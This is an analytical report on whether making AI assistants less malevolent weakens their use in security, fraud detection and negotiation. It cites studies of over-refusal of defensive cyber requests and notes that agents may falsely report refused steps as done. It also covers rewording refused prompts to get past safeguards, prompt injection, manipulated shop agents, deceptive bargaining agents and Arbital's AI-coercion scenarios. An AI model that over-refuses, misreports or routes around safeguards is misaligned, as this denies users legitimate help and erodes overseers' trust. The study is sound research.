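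## What security work requires of a model

An AI assistant that understood malice poorly could still do much of a security team's work well. Security teams seldom have to predict what an angry person will do. They spend most of their time reading logs, installing updates and closing unused accounts, none of which requires judging anyone's character.

### Which tasks need an understanding of motives

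The ratings in this table are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Task | Technical knowledge of attacks | Understanding of motives |
|---|---|---|
| System hardening | A lot | Almost none |
| Malware analysis | A lot | Little |
| Authorised testing | A lot | Some |
| Threat modelling | Some | A lot, but mostly of selfish motives |
| Detecting fraud and social engineering | Some | A lot, especially of the victim |
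| Assessing insider threats | Some | A lot, including revenge |
| Dealing with harassment and coercion | Little | A lot, including cruelty |

System hardening means removing weaknesses before anyone attacks, for instance by closing unused network ports. An open port lets in attackers who want to steal data as well as those who want to cause damage, so the assistant doesn't need to know which kind to expect.

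Malware analysis means taking a malicious program apart to find out what it does. The author's feelings don't change what the program does, but knowing the motive occasionally helps the analyst. If a program encrypts a company's files and offers no way to pay for their return, its author may have wanted to destroy them. An analyst who assumes every attacker wants money could waste days trying to negotiate.

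In authorised testing, a company lets a "red team" attack its systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. The testers need to write working exploits. When they imitate a particular criminal group, they also need to know its habits, but they can copy those habits without understanding hatred.

Threat modelling uses an adversary model most directly. The team lists who might attack, what they want, what resources they have and what they would do next. Most of these attackers will probably be thieves, fraudsters and spies, and an assistant can work out their next steps by reasoning about how they would get what they want. The main danger is that the assistant leaves out an attacker such as a vengeful insider, and the company then plans as if there were no chance of one.

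Fraudsters also tend to want money. To catch them, an assistant mostly has to understand their victims, such as an accountant who pays an urgent invoice on a Friday evening because the request seems to come from the chief executive. Removing malevolence in the narrow sense shouldn't affect this understanding, but the method used to remove it might. Preference training could make a model too trusting, and data filtering could remove the examples of manipulation the model would have learned from.

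The closest evidence, from toxicity filtering and the crime-film experiment, doesn't show how safety training affects scam detection. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same genuine and fraudulent messages before and after safety training, and counting missed scams and false alarms separately.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is both better aligned than its predecessor and much more robust to prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in content such as a web page or email to hijack the model. Prompt injection is roughly phishing aimed at the model itself, so this is encouraging evidence that better behaviour doesn't have to make a model gullible. But a model could resist injections by ignoring all instructions in emails and still be unable to tell an accountant which email is fraudulent. Astra also handles requests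 to commit fraud more safely, but this doesn't show that it can spot fraudsters.

Insider revenge, harassment and coercion are different because the attacker's only aim may be to hurt someone. A model of selfish behaviour can't explain why a man publishes his former manager's home address, because he gains nothing from it beyond hurting the manager. In coercion, the person who copies files may have no hostile motive, so the assistant has to consider who might be threatening them.

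### The administrator's weekend

Suppose the head of security learns that the administrator has left angry and can still log in. Her most valuable step is to close his account, change the shared passwords he knew and check for automated jobs he set up. She doesn't need to predict what he will do, because these measures stop a thief as well as someone who wants revenge. If the company takes them whenever anyone leaves, it isn't accusing him of anything.

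She needs a forecast when a precaution is expensive. Suppose she suspects that he also knows a colleague's password, and that losing the backups would cost the company $200,000. An offline copy would protect them fully for $2,000, so it is worth making if the chance of sabotage is above 1%. An assistant that puts the chance at 10% when the facts warrant 70% would still give the right advice. But if there is no time to make a copy, and the only protection is to shut down everyone's remote access for the weekend at a cost of $50,000, the threshold is 25%. The same underestimate would then lead her to leave the backups exposed.

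The motive also affects where she should look. A thief would take whatever he can sell, so she should check for large downloads of customer data. Someone who wants revenge on his manager may target whatever the manager values most, such as a project she has spent two years on, even if it has no resale value. He may also attack the manager outside the company's systems, for example by sending messages to her family.

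An assistant that doesn't understand revenge could do the most harm when someone asks it how to deal with a vengeful adversary. A stern letter from a company's lawyers gives a thief who wants money a good reason to stop, because he would lose more by being prosecuted than he would gain from a stolen customer list. But a man who already feels humiliated may take the letter as a further insult. The assistant might still recommend it confidently, because it has only considered opponents who want money.

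The assistant should also say that his anger is weak evidence against him. If he is innocent, checking the logs for his old account does him almost no harm, but warning his next employer about him could end his career.

### Refusals in a cyber defence competition

The technical tasks need little understanding of malice, but safety training can still interfere with them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate defensive requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of American students defend live systems against professional attackers. The study used three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B.

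| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Without words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 11.2% |
| With such words | 30.5% |
| With such words and a statement of authorisation | 50.0% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused requests with security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups equivalent in meaning, but judging by the percentages, the neutral group seems to have been all the other requests. Part of the gap could therefore exist because students who wrote "exploit" were asking for riskier things.

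The models refused 21.8% of requests that stated authorisation with a phrase like "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that such a phrase may mark the request as sensitive, or that models may have learned to treat it as a sign of a jailbreak because jailbreak prompts often include the same claim.

The models had the knowledge to answer the requests they refused. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to leave out the statement of authorisation, the refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. One student had asked Llama for a tool that tries default passwords on a network's web applications, to train a team for a competition. Llama refused, but gave a full answer when the request mentioned a "challenge" instead of a competition try-out. New wording can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. Some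 of the models might have answered only because someone asked twice, but that would also mean they had the knowledge.

The reported refusal rates are probably too high, because the automatic classifier counted vague advice as refusal. In a check of 200 answers, it flagged 50% as refusals, while human readers flagged 35%. Newer models may also behave quite differently.

Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a refused request above an answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. A predictor that used a numerical representation of the whole request scored 0.827, whereas one that used only the sensitive words and statements of authorisation scored 0.572. The models therefore seem to refuse requests that resemble harmful ones in meaning. The head of security could run into the same problem, because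 asking how a vengeful man might hurt his manager is very similar to asking for help hurting her. The competition didn't test questions like this.

Refusals are a bigger problem for autonomous agents. A student can reword a request or do the work by hand, but an agent may skip the step and report that it has finished. If an agent has to analyse malware and then harden the system, and the model refuses each step independently at the rates in the table, the agent will complete both steps only 37% of the time (0.657 × 0.562). An agent's standing instructions are also likely to state that it has authorisation, and such statements made refusals more common in the competition.

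Programming the agent to reword refused requests until one succeeds would teach it to get around safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which an automatic reviewer blocks one of an agent's actions. The agent passes if it stops or looks for a safer alternative, and fails if it retries a similar command. It would be safer for a defensive agent to report the refusal to a person, but a team under attack may not have time for this.

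### Vetted access and deliberate limits

OpenAI and Anthropic now handle authorisation mainly outside the conversation, by verifying a security team's identity in advance and then loosening the safeguards for that team's account.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels. Blue removes the separate classifiers that screen cyber requests to supported models, and Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often the two levels completed requests for advanced work, such as bypassing authentication or combining several exploits.

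| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of Sol with further training that added some skills and reduced refusals. But Sol already had much of the ability. It did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on a hard test of writing exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, at least within the standard limit of 300 turns. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the previous cyber model as "primarily trained to be more permissive" and not intended to be significantly more capable.

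Removing the classifiers raised Sol's completion rate by only half a percentage point, so the model itself was refusing nearly all of these requests. Clearer permission may therefore not be enough to get a withheld answer. OpenAI had to retrain the model before vetted users could get the answers.

Defenders also have less access to the newest models. As of November 2026, OpenAI reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol only for Red customers, and individuals can't apply for Red. When it announced the first Astra model, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and that they might stop legitimate defensive work.

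Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, Red Team Access covers authorised attacks, and Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks.

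No tier allows "any request with stated malicious intent". This rule could conceivably cause problems if the head of security asks the model to speak as the vengeful administrator, because her prompt would state a malicious intent that isn't hers.

The safeguards on the public models have been broad. In June 2026, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had automatically passed his routine incident-response work to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who missed the switch could think the model had lost knowledge when it had only withheld an answer. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards just as strong. If Anthropic is right, many of the earlier blocks were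 probably unnecessary.

Defenders can also benefit from a restricted model without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a finished result, such as a security alert or a suggested repair. The customer can't prompt the model, so it is much harder to misuse. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which approved security firms use the company's models on behalf of customers. Indirect access works well for repairing software, but the head of security would need to ask follow-up questions about the administrator.

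Developers also keep some attacking systems in-house. OpenAI used automated red-teaming attackers to search for jailbreaks in Astra before its release. These attackers have to find ways past safeguards, a skill the public model doesn't need.

All of these arrangements leave the knowledge in some model, but developers have also tried to limit the ability itself. Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing Claude Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training, and Moonshot filtered material about cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company avoided training that model on cyber tasks. Opus 5 still became nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, apparently because its general ability improved, but it remained far behind at exploiting them.

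That is a fairly good result for defenders, who can often repair a flaw without writing an exploit for it. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5 make a similar distinction. They let all users search source code for vulnerabilities but block searches of compiled programs, which are more often a sign of an attack. Defenders usually have the source code for their own software but not for the products they buy.

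The vetted programmes cover mainly technical work, and their lists of permitted tasks don't mention insider threats or fraud. Threat modelling comes closest, and Anthropic allows it on its public models without vetting. If an assistant refuses to discuss the administrator, it may well be because of its training about privacy or violence, and a cyber programme wouldn't necessarily stop the refusal.

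### When a loss is worth accepting

A developer might reasonably accept a model that is worse at defence, because the knowledge that defence requires also helps attackers, and they can't extract knowledge the model never had. Refusals are imperfect protection. On OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and OpenAI backs up the model's refusals with classifiers and monitoring.

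Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish true forgetting, which would match retraining without the material, from suppressing a model's behaviour and from weakening its internal representation of the knowledge. They argue that only true forgetting gives meaningful protection for hazardous knowledge, and that none of the methods they review achieves it. Developers who rely on unlearning could therefore suffer the collateral loss without gaining the security.

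The main objection to weakening an aligned model is that attackers don't have to use it. Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can choose models without safeguards or fine-tune the refusals away, while defenders usually have to follow their organisation's rules. If an equally capable model is freely available, weakening the aligned one mostly hurts defenders. The case for accepting a loss of capability is much stronger when the developer's model is well ahead of anything attackers can get, as long as vetted defenders can still use the full version.

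This argument applies much less to knowledge of revenge than to knowledge of exploits. An exploit is useful to anyone who can run it, but the administrator already knows that he hates his manager and what he wants to do about it. A forecast of his behavior therefore helps the head of security, who doesn't know these things, far more than it helps him. The exception is advice about what would hurt a particular person most, which a stalker could use. A developer can train a model to refuse to give that advice without making it worse at predicting what the stalker will do.

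## Negotiation, extortion and defence among many agents

Suppose the administrator deletes nothing on Saturday and instead emails the company to ask for $30,000. His next move now depends partly on how he expects the company to answer, and the company's best answer depends on what it expects him to do. To advise the head of security, the assistant has to represent four facts about him:

- what he would do if he had no way to make the demand
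- what it would cost him to carry out a threat
- whether he values the harm itself
- how he expects the company to respond

### Telling a threat from a hard offer

He might send one of two emails. In the first, he offers to spend two weeks documenting the backup system, which nobody else understands, and says that otherwise he will start a new job on Monday. The work is worth $50,000 to the company and would cost him $10,000 in lost wages. In the second, he says he will delete the backups unless the company pays. Deleting them would cost the company $200,000 and would cost him $5,000, allowing for the chance of prosecution.

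The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, relative to what would have happened if he were selfish and had no way to write.

| Outcome | Administrator | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Offer, company pays | +20 | +20 |
| Offer, company refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, company pays | +30 | −30 |
| Threat, company refuses and he deletes the backups | −5 | −200 |
| Threat, company refuses and he does nothing | 0 | 0 |

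A hard offer can't leave the company worse off than no offer, because the company can always refuse. The threat can leave it worse off, because if the sender keeps his word, the company loses either 30 or 200 that it would have kept if he had never written. Tone doesn't reliably distinguish offers from threats, since either can be polite or rude.

Once the company has refused, a selfish administrator would rather not delete the backups, because deletion costs him 5. The head of security therefore has some reason to doubt the threat, unless the administrator has bound himself in advance, for example with a program that deletes the backups on Sunday whatever he does. If he has to bind himself, the threat is worth making only if he thinks the chance of payment is above 1 in 7, the point at which his expected gain (30 × 1/7) equals his expected loss (5 × 6/7). He would probably not threaten a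 company with a reputation for never paying.

Now suppose he is spiteful and puts a weight of −0.1 on the company's payoff. Deleting the backups is then worth −5 + 0.1 × 200 = 15 to him. He would do it even if he couldn't make a demand, so this is no longer extortion in the strict sense, and a reputation for never paying doesn't protect the company. If the company pays him 30 to avoid losing 200, deletion is still worth 15 to him afterwards, so the payment helps only if he has to give up his access to get it.

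An assistant that can't represent spite could give the head of security bad advice about an extortionist who threatens to delete the backups. It might tell him to refuse because the extortionist has nothing to gain by deleting them, or to pay because the extortionist will have no reason to delete them afterwards. Both arguments are sound if the extortionist is selfish. The head of security can't learn much from the demand about whether the extortionist is selfish or spiteful, because a spiteful one would like the money too.

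Very little spite is enough to change the answer here. Deletion hurts the company 40 times as much as it hurts him, so any weight below −0.025 makes it worthwhile. Stronger spite mainly raises the price of a deal. At a weight of −0.9, deletion is worth 175 to him, and he would give up his access only for more than about $92,000. (Each dollar the company pays is worth $1.90 to him, because he also enjoys its loss.)

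### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Extortion can also happen without any explicit threat. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, studied the Prisoner's Dilemma played over many rounds. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect (betray each other). If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Press and Dyson proved that one player can enforce the relation

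own score − 1 = χ × (opponent's score − 1)

whatever the opponent does. The scores are long-run averages per round, and χ is the extortion factor. With χ = 3, the extortioner takes three-quarters of everything the two players gain above mutual defection. One strategy that does this looks only at the previous round:

| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
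| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 |

Against someone who always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. Its average score per round is (7 × 3 + 4 × 5) / 11 = 3.73, and the opponent's is (7 × 3) / 11 = 1.91. An opponent who never cooperates gets 1, so a selfish player does best by cooperating every time and accepting the smaller share. This is a looser kind of extortion than the administrator's, because defecting also earns the extortioner more in that round.

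Press and Dyson distinguish opponents who only adjust their play to raise their own score from those with a theory of mind, who realise that the extortioner might change her strategy in response to theirs. In simulations with χ = 5, every opponent of the first kind ended up giving the extortioner her maximum score. An opponent with a theory of mind can refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' scores, in the hope of a better split. This works only if the extortioner is paying attention. Press and Dyson write that resistance is "futile" if she has left the strategy running and "gone to lunch". The target therefore needs to know whether anyone on the other side will react, which is hard to tell when the other side is a program.

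People often resist extortion even when cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a computer program, without telling them what they were playing against. The program used an extortionate strategy against half of the students and, against the other half, a generous one that lets the opponent earn at least as much as it does. If the students had maximised their earnings, they would have cooperated in every round and the extortionate programs would have earned the most.

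Instead, the students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones. The extortionate programs beat their opponents but earned only €0.19 to €0.21 a round, compared with about €0.24 for the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those playing generous programs.

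Against the stronger extortionate strategy, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about €0.011 a round and cost the program €0.029. A desire to hurt the program could explain this by itself only if the student put a weight below −0.38 on the program's payoff. But the students may have hoped to make it play more fairly, or may not have noticed that cooperating earned them more. Hilbe and colleagues doubt that slow learning explains the result, because the generous programs were just as hard to work out and offered similar incentives. More than half of the participants said that concern for equality affected their decisions.

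This resistance depends on the circumstances. In a later experiment, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Perhaps people see little point in punishing a machine, in which case AI negotiators could extract concessions that people would refuse each other. People also try extortion themselves. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021), they succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

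Spite should make an extortioner harder to discipline. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* found that extortioners resisted pressure to stop when they earned a bonus for finishing ahead of the other player. A spiteful extortioner gets something like this bonus from the other player's losses. An assistant that expected selfish play would misjudge both the spiteful extortioner and the people who refuse to give in. Aligned models already forecast multi-round bargaining worse than base models do.

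### Losing deterrence and losing understanding

Others may give way to an agent that seems willing to fight at a loss. Macé and colleagues therefore worry that an aligned AI could get worse deals from misaligned competitors that see it as less spiteful.

Macé and colleagues expect that making an AI less spiteful will worsen the deals it gets by a fairly small amount, because other agents will underreact to the change. Those agents may not know what determines the AI's preferences, or may have committed to a course of action that doesn't depend on how spiteful it is. Macé and colleagues also think that reducing spite matters most if alignment fails, in which case the AI getting worse deals would be misaligned and its losses would matter little. On balance, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

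The claim that others won't know how an AI reacts to threats seems weaker for assistants that companies sell to the public. Anyone with an account can find out by bargaining with a copy of the model hundreds of times in private, which nobody can do with a human negotiator.

There are better ways to deter people than spite, however. A company that always prosecutes former employees who damage its systems, to discourage others, can be as frightening as one that enjoys ruining them. Spite also has strategic disadvantages. According to Macé and colleagues, a spiteful agent is more likely to fight when it could have settled, because it loses less from conflict and gains more from victory. They add that spite could stop aligned AIs from forming alliances to deter misaligned ones. When there are many agents, reliable allies may well be more useful than a frightening reputation.

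The worry about exploitation is also separate from how well the assistant understands the administrator, because deterrence depends on what he believes about the assistant. An assistant could predict his behaviour perfectly and still receive more threats because he knows it never retaliates. He might also fear an assistant that misreads him completely.

A negotiating agent trained to be less spiteful may get worse deals because it understands its opponents less well, because they have heard that it is less spiteful, or because it has become too generous. The developer could have the old and new versions negotiate without telling the other parties which is which. If the new version still does worse from the opening offers on, its reputation can't be the reason. The developer would also need to check the agent's forecasts of what its opponents will do, to see whether it understands them less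 well or is only too generous.

### When it helps not to understand a threat

Understanding an adversary can also be a disadvantage. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat can't deter someone who can't receive or understand it. The administrator has no reason to send a demand that expires on Sunday if he knows that the head of security is hiking without a phone signal all weekend and that nobody else can approve a payment.

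*Modeling distant superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, applies a similar idea to advanced AI. It warns against letting an AI think in detail about powerful alien minds. The AI might predict that such a mind would do something terrible unless the AI changed its goals, and give in. The alien mind doesn't have to send a threat, because the AI infers the threat from its own model of the adversary. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes a related danger, in which the distant mind simulates so many copies of the AI that the AI can't tell whether it is one of them.

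To avoid this problem, Arbital proposes designing the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about aliens at all. One commenter on the page finds the concern implausible and fears that raising it would make researchers dismiss other warnings. The reply is that the concern matters for an AI with great computing power whose designers have limited what it tries to do, because a hostile mind it simulated would have no such limits.

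Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* takes the restriction much further. It describes a hypothetical AI that may understand physical objects and technology extremely well but can't model any mind in more detail than a list of approved models allows. The page acknowledges that this restriction would be very severe and would rule out several obvious ways of teaching the AI what people want. A commenter doubts that anyone would accept that loss of ability, and argues that if an AI becomes dangerous when it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it anyway. Such a system would be almost useless for predicting the administrator.

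Whether ignorance protects the company depends on what he wants and what he knows. Here is what he does if the company can't receive or understand his threat:

| Administrator | He knows this | He doesn't know this |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Sends no threat and deletes nothing | May threaten, and deletes the backups if he has bound himself to |
| Spiteful, with a weight of −0.1 | Deletes the backups | Deletes the backups |

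Ignorance protects the company only if the extortionist is selfish and knows the company is ignorant. He then puts the chance of payment at zero, so he would expect only to lose 5 by making a binding threat. If he doesn't know, he may set up the automatic deletion and wait for a reply that never comes. If he is spiteful, he doesn't need a reply, and the company loses the warning his email would have given. Ignorance could work in Arbital's blackmail scenario because the distant mind wants the AI to do something for it. A distant mind that only wanted to cause suffering would have no reason to care whether the AI had thought about that mind.

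Removing malevolence from an assistant wouldn't provide this protection anyway. Understanding "pay or I'll delete the backups" takes no malice, and the administrator would know that the assistant had understood it. The assistant might misjudge only whether he would carry out the threat, which is what the company most needs to know. A firm policy of never paying discourages selfish extortionists just as well as ignorance does, and it lets the company read the email and spend the weekend protecting the backups.

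### Valuing a promise from the other side

An adversary may also make a friendly promise and break it. The board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete to conquer Europe, is useful for studying this because players make private agreements and then reveal their moves simultaneously. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a lie detector from the part of Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI, that estimates how well each player will do after any combination of moves.

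Their method also makes sense outside the game. Suppose the administrator promises to hand over some passwords on Monday if the company leaves his account open until then. The detector would calculate three quantities:

- bait = company's value if it accepts and he keeps his word − company's value if it refuses and he keeps his word
- switch = company's value if it accepts and he keeps his word − company's value if it accepts and he betrays it
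- edge = his value if the company accepts and he betrays it − his value if it refuses and he acts on the same plan

An offer that scores high on all three is tempting, dangerous to believe and profitable to break. A small neural network combines the three scores with a representation of the message's wording.

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 messages between human players, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. For comparison, they gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the message, the state of the board and the moves Cicero expected from the sender. Llama caught 55% of the lies, but it flagged almost half of all messages, and about nine in ten of its flags were wrong. In a second set of games, between people and Cicero, human reviewers agreed with 73% of the detector's flags.

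The detector still missed three-quarters of the lies in the first test. Most of the missed lies contained no specific proposal, so the detector had nothing to value. It would also not help with a farewell email in which the administrator says only that he bears no grudge.

The detector calculates what a proposal is worth to each side, which is good evidence that a system can recognise some treachery without being treacherous itself. But the edge counts only the deceiver's own gains. That is usually enough in Diplomacy, where the territory one player loses generally goes to another. If the administrator wants his account open so that he can delete the backups, he gains nothing and his edge is −5, so his promise would look safer than it is. Including the weight of −0.1 that he places on the company's payoff raises the edge to +15, so the method could probably handle spite if the developer included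 it in the other side's values.

### Agents that understand their counterpart and still give in

An agent can model its adversary accurately and still get a poor deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as the price, warranty and delivery date. In some negotiations, they gave one or both agents a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. The agents identified these priorities accurately and early in their reasoning. Yet when only the seller had a summary, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one.

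The informed agents often made concessions without getting enough in return. The final terms also followed the first price mentioned much more closely than the agents' priorities. Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give and ask for in exchange. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

Someone who saw only the prices might conclude that the sellers didn't understand the buyers. This resembles a withheld answer, although these agents never refused anything. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) requires an agent to state, with each message and action, what type of counterpart it thinks it is facing, so a tester can grade its beliefs separately from its bargaining.

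*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against more unpleasant sellers, who begged for a higher price, used insults and threats, or refused nearly every offer. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at a high reasoning setting, with a 30-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained to negotiate. A higher score means the buyer bargained the price down further.

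| Seller | Trained model | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Insulting and threatening | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Unyielding | 0.13 | 0.02 |

GPT-5.4 surely recognised the insults, but bargained far less effectively against the insulting seller than against the begging one. The smaller model probably did better because its training rewarded good deals, and nothing suggests that it needed to be hostile itself. However, *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) evaluated and fine-tuned bargaining agents, found strategic deception, and warns that it could also appear in real agents trained to maximise financial returns. The insulting sellers in the other study also wanted a higher price, so neither experiment shows how an agent would deal with someone who mainly wants to hurt it.

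Customers who enjoy causing trouble are a little closer to malicious adversaries. In 2025, Anthropic put a Claude model nicknamed Claudius in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube, and it sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. One employee asked why it offered a staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and later announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

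Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius became much better at ordinary business, and the shop had few loss-making weeks, but employees who tried to trick it often still succeeded. One convinced it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for its AI manager. Claudius then confused the name with the job and announced that a human employee was the new chief executive.

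The real manager was another AI agent, Seymour Cash, which was supposed to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic observes that it shared many of Claudius's blind spots, as one would expect because both agents ran on the same underlying model. A company that uses one copy of a model to guard another may therefore get little extra protection against manipulation.

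Procedures worked better. Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and a new tool let it collect payment before ordering anything. These measures, like closing the administrator's account, work without anyone judging a customer's character.

Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". This isn't the same as lacking malice. A shopkeeper who wishes nobody harm can still refuse a discount. But if developers remove malice with preference training that rewards agreeable answers, they may well produce both traits together. The shop also gives some reason to doubt that other agents will underreact, because employees discovered how obliging Claudius was just by chatting with it. (Spite is harder to observe than generosity, so they might have been slower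 to notice its absence.)

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets in which AI agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. The shop, by contrast, had one AI seller and many human customers. Every model tested in the simulated markets strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a good offer. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

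A hostile business in such a market could do a lot of damage without understanding its victims, just by answering first with a bad offer. An accurate adversary model wouldn't help a customer's agent that had already accepted. Making the agent wait for several proposals and compare them would help more, whatever the sellers' motives.

Bansal and colleagues also designed several kinds of manipulation for the businesses to try. Some businesses made up awards or happy customers. Others warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants, or hid instructions in their descriptions that told customers' agents to avoid every competitor. All of these tactics would win the business more orders, so a model of selfish sellers explains them well enough. A customer's agent can protect itself by checking the claims.

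The marketplace operator has more reason to care about motive. As with the surcharge on the shared server, a fine that stops a restaurant owner who spreads rumours for profit might not stop one who spreads them out of hatred for a rival. The operator would do better to remove the second owner from the market.

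## Removing the disposition while keeping the knowledge, and testing the result

Preference training, filtering, unlearning and steering can all weaken a model's understanding of hostile people as a side effect. Developers have proposed designs that restrict what a model does with its knowledge, or move that knowledge elsewhere, instead of removing it. Nobody seems to have tried these designs on malevolence, so the results below concern hazardous biology, hacking, bad advice and deception.

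### Marking hazardous knowledge instead of erasing it

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, propose a method they call token inoculation. They attach a special token to hazardous material during training, then leave the token out when the model is in use. They first applied it to biology, where the same facts can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon:

1. They scored each sentence in a collection of biology documents by whether its wording was closer to laboratory manipulation ("plasmid", "gain-of-function") or to clinical medicine ("patient", "symptom"). They put the token in front of the 40.5% of sentences that scored above a threshold.
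2. They continued pretraining an aligned model on 5,000 of these documents and 10,000 general ones. The model never learned to write the token itself, because they left it out of the loss.
3. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 hazardous questions, with the token just before each answer. For 500 of the same questions, they also included a version without the token, in which the model refuses.
4. They mixed in 7,089 retain examples of ordinary chat, common-sense questions and school science, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

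The table shows the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Virology is the benign subject closest to the hazardous questions.

| Model | Hazardous questions right | Refused | Virology questions right | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 0% | 53.6% | 0% |
| After training, no token | 10.1% | 86.3% | 45.2% | 25.3% |
| After training, token supplied | 80.4% | 0% | 53.6% | 0% |

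The last two rows come from the same weights, so the model still has the knowledge when it withholds the answer. Users can't get the answer by typing the token into a question, and doing so raised the refusal rate to 88.8%. Only the provider can place the token at the start of the model's answer.

Ordinary refusal training on the same retain and refusal data suppressed the hazardous answers more, but it also cut the average score on benign biology, virology and non-technical subjects from 79.7% to 47.9%. Token inoculation cut it only to 74.2%. Lee and colleagues think a model refuses more precisely if it knows the answer it is refusing to give. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers among the hazardous training examples from 30% to 100%. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing only the hazardous questions (a rank correlation of 0.54 across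 24 runs). Even so, the model in the table refused a quarter of the virology questions.

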